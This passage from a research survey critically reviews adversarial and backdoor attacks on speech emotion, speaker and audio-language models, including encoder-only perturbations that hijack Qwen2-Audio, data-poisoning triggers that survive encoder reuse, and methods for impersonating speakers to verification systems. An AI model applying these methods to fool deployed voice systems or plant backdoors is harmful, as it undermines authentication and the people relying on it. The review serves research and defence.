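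| IEMOCAP, Emo18 | STAA-Net | 25.0% | 71.2% | 79.2% | 46.4% | 51.2% |
| IEMOCAP, wav2vec 2.0 | Gradient descent | 15.9% | 54.4% | 47.5% | 91.8% | 35.7% |
| IEMOCAP, wav2vec 2.0 | STAA-Net | 4.6% | 61.9% | 54.6% | 65.3% | 45.6% |

Gradient descent was usually stronger against the model it used, but STAA-Net was better against every model it had not trained on. This is probably because gradient descent fits each perturbation to one clip and one model, whereas STAA-Net's generator has to learn patterns that work on many clips. Once trained, STAA-Net took 0.01 seconds per clip, compared with 0.6 to 2.3 seconds for gradient descent. The transfer results are unstable, however, as the attack trained on Emo18 fooled WavLM on 54 percent of the DEMoS validation clips but only 28 percent of the test clips.

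Sparse perturbations are not necessarily quiet. On DEMoS, Chang and colleagues report perturbations that peak about 17 decibels below the peak of the speech. They call this imperceptible, citing a threshold close to 20 decibels. By a nearly identical measure, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were about 14 decibels quieter.

Comparing peaks makes a sparse perturbation seem louder than it is on average. If one sample in 16 changes by the full 0.05, the root-mean-square level is 0.05/4, or 0.0125. Against speech with a typical level of 0.05, that gives an ordinary signal-to-noise ratio of 12 decibels. The exact ratio depends on the recording, but noise at that level is easy to hear. Changes to isolated samples also tend to sound like clicks or crackle, because an abrupt jump spreads its energy across all frequencies. Only a listening test could settle whether people notice the perturbation.

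The most recent sparse attack, *SIGMA* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026), changes the features of self-supervised encoders. It first computes a saliency map, which scores each feature value by how much it contributed to the model's decision. The highest-scoring values form a mask, and the attack can change only those values, each by a limited amount. The saliency map attack on spectrograms used a similar idea but recalculated its ranking as it ran. *SIGMA* saves time because it computes the mask once and can reuse it with other models and other sparse attacks.

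Sun and colleagues tested SIGMA on IEMOCAP and on TESS, a set of short English phrases spoken by two actresses. They describe its success rates as competitive with other attacks under the same limits, and report a trade-off between the attack's success and "explanation consistency". The term presumably means that the saliency map for the attacked input resembles the original map, so that someone inspecting it would notice nothing odd. Having to keep the map similar leaves an attacker fewer ways to change the label.

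Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a success rate of 75.34 percent for transferred attacks by Sun and colleagues on IEMOCAP. The listing doesn't include the models or the size of the changes, so the figure can't be compared with STAA-Net's.

### Can altered features become sound?

The values in a spectrogram constrain one another. Facchinetti and colleagues computed each frame from 368 samples, which gives energies at frequencies about 43 hertz apart, roughly 23 of them below 1,000 hertz. More than 40 of the 128 mel bands cover that range and are computed from those 23 energies, so neighbouring bands must rise and fall together. The saliency map attack does not include this constraint, so it can raise one band and leave the next unchanged, a pattern that no sound could produce.

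An attacker could still look for a recording whose spectrogram is close to the altered one. The decisive test is to rebuild the sound, compute its spectrogram again, and check whether the model still gives the wrong label. Facchinetti and colleagues rebuilt some audio and say that listeners usually notice the attack because the volume drops. But they report accuracies for the altered spectrograms, not for spectrograms recomputed from the rebuilt audio.

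The drop in volume is also hard to reconcile with an attack that changes about one cell in 300. The drop may come from the conversion, for instance if the software rescales the sound to fit a few loud outliers. In that case the model would receive input quite different from the spectrogram that fooled it.

Encoder features are at least as constrained. In an encoder such as wav2vec 2.0, each vector depends on a long stretch of the recording, so a change to the sound normally affects many vectors. SIGMA changes only selected values, and there may be no recording from which the encoder would produce the altered features. An attacker who knows the encoder could search for a waveform that comes close, but might need a much louder perturbation than the small change in the features suggests.

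Two papers from June 2026 describe ways to turn altered features into sound. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) uses a neural codec, which compresses a recording into a small set of numbers and decodes them back into sound. The attack changes the numbers before decoding, so the output is always playable. It cut the accuracy of a spoken-command classifier from 98.4 to 3.4 percent and took less than 0.01 seconds per clip. When the attack had to make the classifier report a chosen command, it succeeded 77.7 percent of the time. The other experiments covered environmental sounds and speaker verification.

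*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters speech features, then uses a vocoder to generate the attacked recording from them. The attack caused character error rates of 67 to 70 percent on Mandarin speech against a small version of the transcription system Whisper, even with defences in place.

These results make it plausible that someone could turn a feature attack on emotion recognition into sound. But codecs and vocoders rebuild the whole voice, and may change its tone even if they preserve the words. An experiment would need a control clip that went through the same software without an attack, and listeners to confirm that the emotion had not changed.

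Until then, the results of Ren and colleagues, Facchinetti and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues mainly show how sensitive the classifiers are to changes in their inputs. The results would apply directly to a system where the user's device computes the features and sends them to a server, because an attacker who controls the device could alter the features without making any sound.

### What can be compared?

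| Study | What it changes | Data and number of emotions | Size of change | Main result | Playable sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues | Waveform | FAU-AIBO and IEMOCAP, 2 | Up to twice the existing noise amplitude | Error 32% → 57% and 44% → 67% | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | Waveform | IEMOCAP, 4 | McAdams coefficient 0.8 | Accuracy 64–78% → 9–10% | Yes |
| Chang and colleagues | Waveform | DEMoS, 7; IEMOCAP, 4 | At most 0.05 or 0.01, on 5–25% of samples | Success 65–79% on the model used in training, 28–82% on others | Yes |
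| Ren and colleagues | Spectrogram | DEMoS, 7 | No fixed limit | Recall 26–39% after lifelong learning on three models | Not shown |
| Facchinetti and colleagues | Spectrogram | EmoDB, EMOVO and RAVDESS, 5 each | About 0.3% of cells or fewer (saliency map attack) | Accuracy 87–91% → 1–2% | Rebuilt, with an audible drop in volume |
| Sun and colleagues | Encoder features | IEMOCAP and TESS | Limited changes within a mask | Success described as competitive | Not shown |

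The attacks cannot be fairly ranked by the figures in this table. An error rate of 57 percent is worse than guessing when there are two emotions but far better than guessing when there are seven. The limits on the changes are not comparable either, since a limit of 0.05 on audio samples is in different units from one of 0.25 on standardised spectrograms. Facchinetti and colleagues and Gao and colleagues also probably tested models on speakers who were in the training data, whereas the models attacked with DEMoS were tested on new speakers.

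For the same reasons, the studies can't show whether attacks have become stronger since 2018. Comparisons within a study are more reliable because the data and models stay the same. The two best-supported findings from these comparisons are that STAA-Net transfers better than gradient descent under the limits Chang and colleagues set, and that the saliency map attack needs far smaller average changes to a spectrogram than the other white-box methods.

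Several studies also address which model an attacker should practise on. Ren and colleagues conclude that a shallow network produces more transferable attacks than a deep one. STAA-Net had the opposite result on DEMoS, where training on the large wav2vec 2.0 model gave higher success rates against both Zhao19 and WavLM than training on the small Emo18. On IEMOCAP, Emo18 was the better choice against both targets, although the generator trained on it also changed five times as many samples. An attacker therefore can't tell from a model's size alone whether it will make a good substitute for an unknown target.

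## How do pretrained speech models and poisoned training data change the threat?

A developer who builds on a public self-supervised encoder, such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM, often trains only the head, a small final part that turns the encoder's output into labels. The simplest head averages the encoder's vectors over the recording and applies one linear layer. For four emotions and vectors of 1,024 numbers, that layer has 4,100 parameters, while the encoder has roughly 300 million. An attacker who downloads the same encoder therefore has almost the whole system.

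Reusing public components also lets an attacker compromise a system before it is built. Anyone who can tamper with the published encoder, or with the recordings used to train the head, can plant an error that appears only when the attacker triggers it.

### What can an attacker do with the encoder alone?

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) ran the first test in *Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning*. They used SUPERB, a public benchmark in which many speech tasks share one encoder with frozen parameters. Each task has its own head, which also learns how much weight to give each encoder layer.

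Their "limited-knowledge" attacker has the encoder but doesn't know the task, the head or the layer weights. Their "zero-knowledge" attacker lacks even the encoder and computes the attack on a different one. Neither can aim for a label, so both simply push the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value. If $z(x)$ is the average of the features from all layers, the attacker's problem is

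$$\text{maximise } \lVert z(x+\eta)-z(x)\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\eta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

Wu and colleagues solved it with the basic iterative method. For comparison, they added random noise of the same strength. The table gives accuracy on the emotion and speaker tasks, and its last column gives the word error rate for transcription.

| Encoder under attack | Source of the perturbation | Emotion | Speaker identification | Speaker verification | Word error rate |
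|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | wav2vec 2.0 | 79.3% | 81.3% | 91.7% | 19.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | 87.3% | 87.7% | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Random noise | 95.7% | 97.7% | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| HuBERT | HuBERT | 78.3% | 76.3% | 88.3% | 26.8% |
| HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | 91.0% | 93.7% | 96.7% | 1.9% |
| HuBERT | Random noise | 99.0% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 0.05% |

Without a perturbation, every accuracy in the table was 100 percent and the word error rate was zero. No emotion recogniser is that good, so Wu and colleagues must have kept only clips that the systems already handled correctly, although they describe the 100 test clips per run as a random selection. An emotion accuracy of 79 percent therefore means the attack made about one in five correct answers wrong.

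The noise control, which Gong and Poellabauer's experiment lacked, shows that most of this damage came from the perturbation's design. Attacks computed on the other encoder lowered emotion accuracy by about 8 points more than noise did, but with wav2vec 2.0 as the target, the standard deviation across the three runs was 6 points, so the evidence for transfer is weak.

The attack moved the encoder's output a long way. On the transcription task, it displaced the features of wav2vec 2.0 by 81 percent of their own length, compared with 30 percent for noise. But a linear head responds only to movement in certain directions, and an attacker who doesn't know the head can't choose them. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, give a condition under which the label is safe:

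$$\lVert z(x+\eta)-z(x)\rVert_2 < m(x)$$

Here $z$ is the weighted mix of layers that the head uses, and $m(x)$ is the distance from the clean features to the nearest boundary between two labels. Moving the features further than $m(x)$ may still leave the label unchanged if the movement runs parallel to the boundary. An attacker who knows the head can move them straight towards the boundary.

Mousavi and colleagues tested attacks that use that knowledge against linear heads on frozen large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. They limited the perturbation to 30 decibels below the speech, or about 3 percent of its amplitude. Accuracy on four emotions from IEMOCAP fell from 67.5, 68.9 and 71.2 percent to 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3 percent. Speaker identification accuracy fell from between 88 and 94 percent to below 1 percent. The scoring was strict, since an answer counted as correct only if it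 survived four different attacks. The attacks were also newer than those of Wu and colleagues, so knowledge of the head explains only part of the difference between the two studies.

A realistic attacker probably falls between these cases and would train a substitute head on a public corpus. STAA-Net's attacks transferred from wav2vec 2.0 to WavLM, which suggests that this could work even if the target uses a different encoder.

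Wu and colleagues also gave five people an ABX listening test with 36 pairs of original and attacked clips. The listeners got 106 of 180 answers right (58.89 percent). Guessing would produce a score that high only about once in a hundred tests, so some listeners probably noticed something in some clips, although Wu and colleagues conclude that people can't hear the perturbation. The perturbation's loudness is also uncertain, because the paper gives a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.67 without a unit. If that is a percentage, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 22 decibels for a power ratio or about 43 for an amplitude ratio.

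### Audio-language models

An audio-language model takes a recording and a written question, such as "How does this caller feel?", and answers in text. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as an encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model accepts, and the language model itself. Some models convert the sound into discrete tokens from a limited set, while others pass on continuous vectors. Luo and colleagues say that continuous vectors preserve more of the tone of voice but also give an attacker more room to interfere. They present this as a consequence of the design rather than an experimental result. If they are right, the models best suited to judging emotion may be the easiest to disturb.

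The encoder in such a model is often public even when the rest is not. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) exploited this in Qwen2-Audio, an open model that uses the encoder of the transcription system Whisper. They computed a universal perturbation, a single signal that works when added to almost any recording. It moves the encoder's output towards the output for a spoken target phrase. Computing it requires only the encoder's gradients, not the language model, so the attack ran 3.7 times as fast as one on the full system and used half the memory.

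Ziv and colleagues computed one perturbation for each of three target phrases, which could change each audio sample by up to 0.02. They tested each perturbation on 1,000 recordings from each of three speech collections that they had not used to compute it. Average success ranged from 72.8 to 92.6 percent, while random noise within the same limit never succeeded. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1, the signal-to-noise ratio could be as low as 14 decibels, and people would hear noise at that level. Ziv and colleagues call the perturbation subtle, but they support this with spectrograms rather than a listening test.

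They counted an attack as successful when the model's transcription exactly matched the target phrase. The result therefore concerns words, even though the system could also answer questions about the voice. It also comes from a single model, and the attackers had its exact encoder. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of models that combine sound, video and text, reports success of up to 96 percent for attacks on the encoder's output, but limited transfer to models with a different encoder. Attacks seem to transfer far better between models that share an encoder than between models whose encoders are merely similar.

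Other attacks on these models have different aims. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) describes short sounds that silence the model or make it transcribe English when the user asked for a French translation. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model generate answers of the maximum length, which wastes computing power.

There seem to be few or no published attacks that alter a recording to make an audio-language model misjudge the speaker's emotion, sex or age. The method of Ziv and colleagues could be adapted by making the target an angry voice instead of a phrase, but nobody appears to have tested this. Such a test would first have to establish that the model can detect the emotion, because the speech models tested on frustrated speakers missed the frustration. Researchers have, however, made an audio-language model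 give false answers about speakers by poisoning its training data.

### Planting a backdoor in an emotion recogniser

Huang, Xie and Zhang studied the simplest form of the attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, published in June 2026. "TTS" stands for text-to-speech, and their trigger is a snippet of synthetic speech in a neutral voice. It lasts a tenth as long as the average clip in the corpus. The attacker picks some of the training clips at random, adds the trigger $g$ four fifths of the way through each, starting at sample $\tau$, and changes the label to "angry":

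$$\tilde x(s)=x(s)+g(s-\tau),\qquad \tilde y=\text{angry}$$

The trigger always appears with the label "angry" in the poisoned clips, so the model learns to rely on it, while still learning to recognise emotion normally from the untouched clips.

Huang and colleagues trained models on four corpora with the encoders data2vec, UniSpeech-SAT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. Across poisoning rates of up to 60 percent, the poisoned models averaged 84.63 percent accuracy on clean speech, compared with 86.99 percent for models without a backdoor, so ordinary testing would seldom reveal the attack. The loss was almost zero on the Arabic corpus and 4.6 points on the English one, where accuracy fell from 77.1 to 67.6 percent in the worst case, with data2vec.

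The next table gives the attack success rate when 60 percent of the training clips were poisoned.

| Corpus | Language and number of emotions | data2vec | UniSpeech-SAT | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANAD | Arabic, 3 | 100.0% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 88.0% |
| CaFE | French, 7 | 74.1% | 87.9% | 75.9% | 62.1% |
| CASIA | Mandarin, 6 | 45.8% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 37.5% |
| JL Corpus | English, 10 | 88.2% | 77.8% | 82.6% | 66.0% |

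These results don't support the abstract's claim of high success at "low poisoning ratios". Huang and colleagues tried no share below 10 percent, and they plot success against the poisoning share only for the English corpus. On that corpus, the wav2vec 2.0 model needed about 40 percent to exceed 80 percent success, data2vec needed about 50, and the other two needed more. Even 40 percent is not a low ratio, because an attacker who can change that many training clips and their labels more or less controls the dataset.

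When all the training clips were poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 90 percent for all four encoders, and accuracy on clean speech fell to between 22 and 29 percent. But every training clip was then labeled "angry", so a model that had learned to answer "angry" to everything would score 100 percent on attack success without responding to the trigger.

The formula for success has the same weakness at lower shares. It counts every test clip that the model labels angry after the attacker adds the trigger, including clips that were angry to begin with. If a share $p$ of the test clips are angry and the model labels all of them correctly, a measured rate $S$ corresponds to a rate among the other clips of

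$$S'=\frac{S-p}{1-p}.$$

With three equal classes, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would still have a "success rate" of 33 percent. Roughly assuming that the Mandarin corpus has six emotions of equal size, the correction lowers the average success from 53 to 44 percent and WavLM's from 37.5 to 25 percent. It changes little where success was already close to 100 percent.

One figure in Huang and colleagues' paper is hard to reconcile with a working backdoor. It shows how the poisoned wav2vec 2.0 model labelled clips from the French corpus that contained the trigger. On average, only 2 percent of the clips in each of the seven classes kept their correct label. If the trigger made the model answer "angry", the clips that really were angry should have kept their label, and that class alone would have raised the average to about 14 percent. The largest shares that the paper mentions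 for any single wrong label are 47, 40 and 38 percent. Unless the figure contains an error or comes from a test with a different share of poisoned data, the trigger seems to have scattered the predictions over several emotions.

They call the trigger imperceptible but report neither its loudness nor a listening test. They also describe the backdoor as transferable between models, although they poisoned each model separately. Text-to-speech does make triggers easy to produce, but the experiment can't show that it makes the attack more effective, because they didn't compare the synthetic voice with a tone or a recorded word.

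An attacker who changes the labels on training clips risks being caught, because anyone who plays a happy clip marked "angry" may notice the mismatch. Honest annotators often disagree about emotion, though, which makes a wrong label less suspicious. An attacker may not have to change labels at all. In *Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems*, Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024) poisoned 10 percent of the training data of a system that identifies what a speaker wants done, without changing any labels, and their attack succeeded 99.8 percent of the time.

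### Backdoors that travel with the encoder

Huang and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of backdoors in speech emotion recognition. This is true at most of dedicated emotion classifiers, because eight months earlier Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) had planted a backdoor in a speech language model that reports a speaker's words, emotion, sex and age. Their paper, *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, first appeared in October 2025 as *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*.

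The trigger was the click of a typewriter key, 220 milliseconds long and as loud as the speech. A listener would hear it but might take it for background noise. The researchers set the poisoning share to 7.5 percent and skipped clips that already had the target label. Because the six emotions had similar numbers of clips, about 6 percent of the clips were poisoned in the emotion attack. They trained a separate model for each attack, with "angry", "female" or an age of 25 as the target.

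The emotion test used CREMA-D, a set of 12 sentences spoken by 91 actors, with different speakers in the training and test data. The trigger produced "angry" in 93.7 percent of cases with a WavLM encoder, 97.9 with HuBERT, 99.4 with Whisper and 74.1 with wav2vec 2.0. With WavLM, the attack succeeded 94.4 percent of the time on sex and 94.2 percent on age, but with wav2vec 2.0 it succeeded only 75.4 and 51.8 percent of the time. These results are much stronger evidence that a backdoor can work with little poisoned data than the results at a poisoning share of 60 percent.

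The claim that the backdoor leaves normal performance intact is less certain. On clean emotional speech, poisoned models ranged from 6.5 points less accurate than unpoisoned ones with HuBERT to 8.9 points more accurate with Whisper. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a model by that much, so random variation in training probably shifts accuracy by several points, which could hide a real loss.

A single click changed the predicted emotion but not the transcript. To make the model output a chosen sentence, Fortier and colleagues had to repeat the click roughly once a second throughout the recording. Repeating it made the attack on emotion about 10 percent less successful. One click influences only the nearest words of a transcript, while one salient event can decide the emotion label for a whole clip.

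Fortier and colleagues then froze the poisoned WavLM encoder and trained the rest of a new system on clean data. The transcription backdoor disappeared, but the emotion backdoor still worked in 63.5 percent of cases, and the new system's accuracy on clean speech was 67.4 percent. A developer who downloaded this encoder would therefore have built a compromised emotion recogniser even with clean training data. When only the poisoned connector or only the poisoned language model was reused, the emotion backdoor worked in 19 and 17 percent of cases respectively, about what guessing among six emotions would give.

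The emotion attack still succeeded 91 percent of the time when the encoder was clean and frozen and only the training data for the rest of the system was poisoned. The reuse experiment doesn't show how well a backdoor would survive in a general-purpose encoder that developers apply to other recordings, because the attackers had adapted their encoder to the same emotion corpus that the victim used.

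### Voices and emotions as triggers

Clicks and synthetic snippets can trigger a backdoor, but a listener or a filter might catch these added sounds. Earlier audio backdoors used ultrasonic tones, birdsong and footsteps, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026). In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), different clicks made a system identify the speaker as any of up to 50 people, with success rates of up to 95 percent. Other researchers have tried to avoid added sounds by using a property of the voice itself as the trigger.

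*Fake the Real* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2023) used voice conversion, which makes a recording sound as if another person had spoken the same words. The researchers converted 1 percent of the training clips to a chosen voice and relabelled them. The attack succeeded more than 99 percent of the time on both spoken commands and speaker recognition, and ten listeners judged none of the clips they heard abnormal. Further training on clean data halved the success rate on commands but had little effect on speaker recognition.

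In Ye and colleagues' attack, the model learned to react to the chosen voice as the particular conversion software reproduced it, rather than to the voice itself. New clips converted to that voice activated the backdoor 92 to nearly 100 percent of the time, and clips converted to other voices seldom did. Real recordings of the person with the chosen voice never activated it.

That finding casts doubt on *EmoAttack*, which uses emotional speech as the trigger for attacks on other speech tasks. Yao, Xing and colleagues (2024) used software that preserves the words and the speaker to convert mostly neutral clips to an emotion such as anger. They then relabelled the clips with a chosen command or speaker. With 50 to 60 poisoned clips, the attack succeeded more than 99.9 percent of the time on every model, while six other kinds of trigger needed between 250 and 600 clips. Accuracy on clean speech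 changed by less than 1 point.

Yao and colleagues attribute this to emotion, and they found that angry and happy conversions worked fastest. But a separate emotion recogniser detected the intended emotion in only about 75 percent of the converted clips. If emotion were the trigger, more of the attacks should have failed. The recogniser may have made some mistakes, but the poisoned models may also have learned traces that the conversion software leaves in every clip. Testing the models on people who really sound angry would show whether emotion is the trigger.

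*EmoBack* (Schoof, Conti and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem because it involves no conversion. It uses recordings of actors speaking in several emotions and relabels, for example, sad clips from many speakers as belonging to one target speaker. A model trained on these labels should then identify anyone who sounds sad as that person. In the paper's scenario, a suspect puts on a sad voice to evade police monitoring of telephone calls.

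Schoof and colleagues tested three speaker identification networks on English and Chinese recordings and on RAVDESS, with 5 or 10 percent of the training data poisoned. The highest attack success rate was 98.9 percent, for neutral speech in Chinese, and accuracy on clean clips never fell below 86.4 percent. In English, with 10 percent poisoned, the trigger worked on the weakest network between 52 and 76 percent of the time. Success was lower on RAVDESS, which they attribute to its small size.

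Their poisoning method makes the attack look easier than it would be in practice. They reached the intended share by deleting clips with the trigger emotion until only that proportion remained. This left few or no correctly labelled sad clips to contradict the false association. A real attacker who could only add or relabel recordings would have to overcome the effect of the correctly labelled sad speech already in the dataset.

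Neutral speech, the trigger in the most successful attack, would also make the attack easy for the system's operator to notice. Most people sound neutral most of the time, so the poisoned system would keep naming the same person. Schoof and colleagues left out clips with the trigger emotion when they calculated accuracy on clean clips, so the reported figure doesn't reflect this problem. Sadness is a more practical trigger because it is rarer, and it worked almost as well, with success rates of about 94 percent on the two stronger networks for male English speakers.

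## How vulnerable are systems that judge identity, speaker traits or health?

Speaker recognition is the best-studied of these tasks. A verification system checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. A closed-set identification system picks the most likely person from an enrolled group, and an open-set system can also decide that the voice belongs to nobody in the group. All three rely on an encoder $F$, a network that turns a recording into a vector called a voice embedding. Developers train it to give similar vectors to recordings of the same person and dissimilar vectors to recordings of different people.

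### How a system decides who is speaking

When a user enrols, the system stores the embedding of a recording $y$. When someone later claims to be that user, the system computes the embedding of the new recording $x$ and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{F(x)\cdot F(y)}{\lVert F(x)\rVert_2\,\lVert F(y)\rVert_2}$$

The system accepts the speaker if the score $s$ reaches a threshold $\theta$. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but rejects more genuine users. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of strangers accepted equals the share of genuine users rejected. Random guessing would give 50 percent. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured an equal error rate of 0.97 percent, at a threshold of 0.42, for the widely used encoder ECAPA-TDNN in *AS2T*.

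### Making a voice unrecognisable

Park and Kim (2026), in *An Effective Energy Mask-Based Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition*, tried to hide speakers' identities by changing only the louder parts of their speech, where the speech helps mask the change. Their program calculates the energy at each time and frequency, ignores the top 5 percent of values, and takes the highest remaining value as a reference. The attack may alter the speech only where its energy is at least 1 percent of that reference. Park and Kim write in their conclusion that the method targets low-energy regions, but their equations exclude those regions.

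They attacked three encoders with full knowledge of each, using audiobook recordings of 116 speakers. The table gives equal error rates.

| Encoder | No attack | Four ordinary gradient attacks | Two masked attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetSE34-L | 0.25% | 41.7–43.5% | 42.6–44.0% |
| ResNetSE34-V | 0.01% | 40.1–42.3% | 42.6% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 6.38% | 41.7–43.2% | 42.4–43.4% |

Masking hardly made the attack stronger, but it improved the sound quality. The best masked attack beat the best ordinary one by less than 0.6 points on every encoder, although Park and Kim claim in their introduction a success rate 20 percent higher than that of conventional methods. The iterative masked attack had a signal-to-noise ratio of 38 decibels, against about 34 for the basic iterative method and 28 for the fast gradient sign method. It also scored better on software that estimates perceived quality, but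 Park and Kim ran no listening test.

They didn't test random noise as a control either. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, random noise as strong as the attack changed at most 1 percent of verification decisions, so noise alone probably doesn't explain such a large rise.

The equal error rate may understate the damage, because calculating it means choosing a new threshold after the attack, whereas an operator sets the threshold in advance. If strangers' scores stay the same, the operator's threshold is higher than the new one, so it would reject at least 40 percent of the attacked genuine recordings and probably many more.

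### Passing as a chosen person

An embedding can be pictured as a direction from a central point. With a threshold of 0.42, the system accepts any direction within about 65 degrees of the enrolled voice. In 200 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.07, so almost no random direction falls within that angle. Real voices aren't random directions, and the system occasionally accepts a stranger. Still, moving an embedding far in almost any direction makes the voice unrecognisable to the system, while impersonating someone requires moving it towards one particular region.

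Chen and colleagues compared these aims on an open-set system with ten enrolled speakers, a known ECAPA-TDNN encoder and a perturbation budget of 0.002. The single-step attack used the whole budget, and the multi-step attacks took steps of 0.0004. The table shows attack success rates for the best loss function in each case.

| What the attacker wants | One full step | Two small steps | Five small steps |
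|---|---|---|---|
| An enrolled speaker rejected as a stranger | 83.9% | 98.2% | 100% |
| A stranger accepted as any enrolled speaker | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
| A stranger accepted as a randomly chosen enrolled speaker | 34.3% | 93.4% | 99.9% |
| An enrolled speaker accepted as a randomly chosen other one | 9.7% | 67.9% | 100% |

Passing as a chosen person is harder than passing as any enrolled user, because a stranger who accepts any identity can target the closest match. *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (2022) uses a related idea, optimising a recording to match a share of users without knowing who they are or how they sound. The task is hardest for an enrolled speaker, because the attack has to overcome a high score for the speaker's own identity as well as raise the score for another.

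When an attacker has full knowledge of the model, a few more steps remove nearly all of these differences. In ordinary verification, the differences were small even after one step, which made the system reject 68.7 percent of genuine recordings and accept 56.9 percent of strangers' recordings. With two small steps, the attack worked slightly better on the strangers' recordings.

When the attacker doesn't know the model, impersonating a speaker is much harder than making a genuine speaker unrecognisable. Yao, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Interpretable Spectrum Transformation Attacks to Speaker Recognition*, computed perturbations on ECAPA-TDNN and tried them on three other verification systems. To avoid fitting the perturbation too closely to one model, their program randomly strengthened and weakened parts of the spectrum 20 times at each step and averaged the gradients. Impersonation succeeded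 in 34 to 54 percent of cases, compared with 13 to 22 percent for the basic iterative method. Making a genuine speaker unrecognisable succeeded in about 79 to 84 percent. The paper doesn't state this second range, which is calculated here from its overall and impersonation success rates, given that half the 1,000 test pairs were of each kind. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged about 33 decibels.

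RawNet3, which takes raw audio samples as input, was the easiest of the three targets to fool. But when Yao and colleagues computed their attack on RawNet3, it almost never worked, even against RawNet3 itself. They conclude that attacks computed on spectral features transfer better than attacks computed on raw samples. The failure also suggests that RawNet3's gradients are of little use to an attacker, but perturbations computed on other models can still fool it.

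In closed-set identification, the attack made two unseen models name the chosen speaker in only 27.7 and 17.8 percent of cases. The results for RawNet3 on this task look unreliable because its error rate was exactly 90.0 percent under five of six attacks, the same rate a system with ten enrolled speakers would have if it named the same person every time.

An attacker who knows the encoder can reuse one perturbation for every sentence. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, used 15 recordings of an attacker to compute one repeating sound that makes the attacker pass as a chosen target, whatever the attacker says. On new sentences, it succeeded 98.7 percent of the time when attacker and target were the same sex and 96.4 percent when they weren't, although sounds for different-sex pairs took about twice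 as many steps to compute. At signal-to-noise ratios of 22 to 24 decibels, the sound was probably audible.

### Impersonation with generated speech

Attackers can also use generated speech to impersonate someone, sometimes with very little information. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (Duan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs only a few seconds of the target's speech and no queries to the system. The attacker uses voice conversion to turn that sample into many synthetic recordings, trains a substitute model on them, and computes adversarial examples on the substitute. These examples fooled open-source systems in 45.8 to 80.8 percent of cases.

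Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, assumed an attacker who has no recording of the victim but can submit speech and see the similarity score. They trained a network to turn an embedding back into speech, then used the scores to work out which embedding to aim for. The attack succeeded up to 91.65 percent of the time with 50 queries, while FakeBob, an earlier method that adjusts the waveform directly, needs at least 10,000.

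A simplified calculation suggests why 50 may be enough. Each score measures how far the enrolled vector extends in the direction of a vector the attacker submitted. In 200 dimensions, 50 measurements in perpendicular directions recover a component of the enrolled vector that is typically $\sqrt{50/200}=0.5$ of its full length. A voice whose vector points in the direction of that component would score about 0.5, above the threshold of 0.42 in the earlier example. This assumes that the attacker's encoder arranges voices much as the victim's does.

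These generated recordings don't have to resemble an original recording, so they fall outside the strict definition of an adversarial example. Voice clones are even further from that definition, because a good clone also sounds like the victim to people. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that clones had an average cosine similarity above 0.55 with the voices they copied, close to the 0.6 to 0.8 typical of two genuine recordings of the same person. The verification system accepted genuine recordings of other people only 0.01 percent of the time but often accepted the clones. An attacker with a good sample of the victim's voice may therefore not need a perturbation.

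### One perturbation, two systems

A perturbation designed to change a transcript can also change who seems to be speaking. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) used Carlini and Wagner's method to make DeepSpeech transcribe recordings of 109 English speakers as 16 chosen phrases. They compared the attacked recordings with the originals using two speaker encoders that the attack had not targeted. They measured the share of speakers that a system still recognises when its threshold accepts one stranger in a thousand.

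With the targets "yes" and "open the door", both encoders still recognised every speaker. With "call emergency services", they recognised 97 and 98 percent. In the worst case, a 19-word sentence, ECAPA-TDNN recognised only 44 percent of speakers and the other encoder 72 percent.

The length of the target and the loudness of the perturbation explain these results better than phonetics does. Dar and colleagues attribute part of the effect to phonetics and say that hissing consonants are especially unstable. But their own example "Shhh she sees the sea fish", which is full of such consonants, left at least 99 percent of speakers recognisable, more than a sentence about a quick brown fox did. Longer targets needed stronger perturbations, and the signal-to-noise ratio ranged from about 40 decibels down to 15. A control with equally loud noise would have shown how much of the effect was specific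 to the attack.

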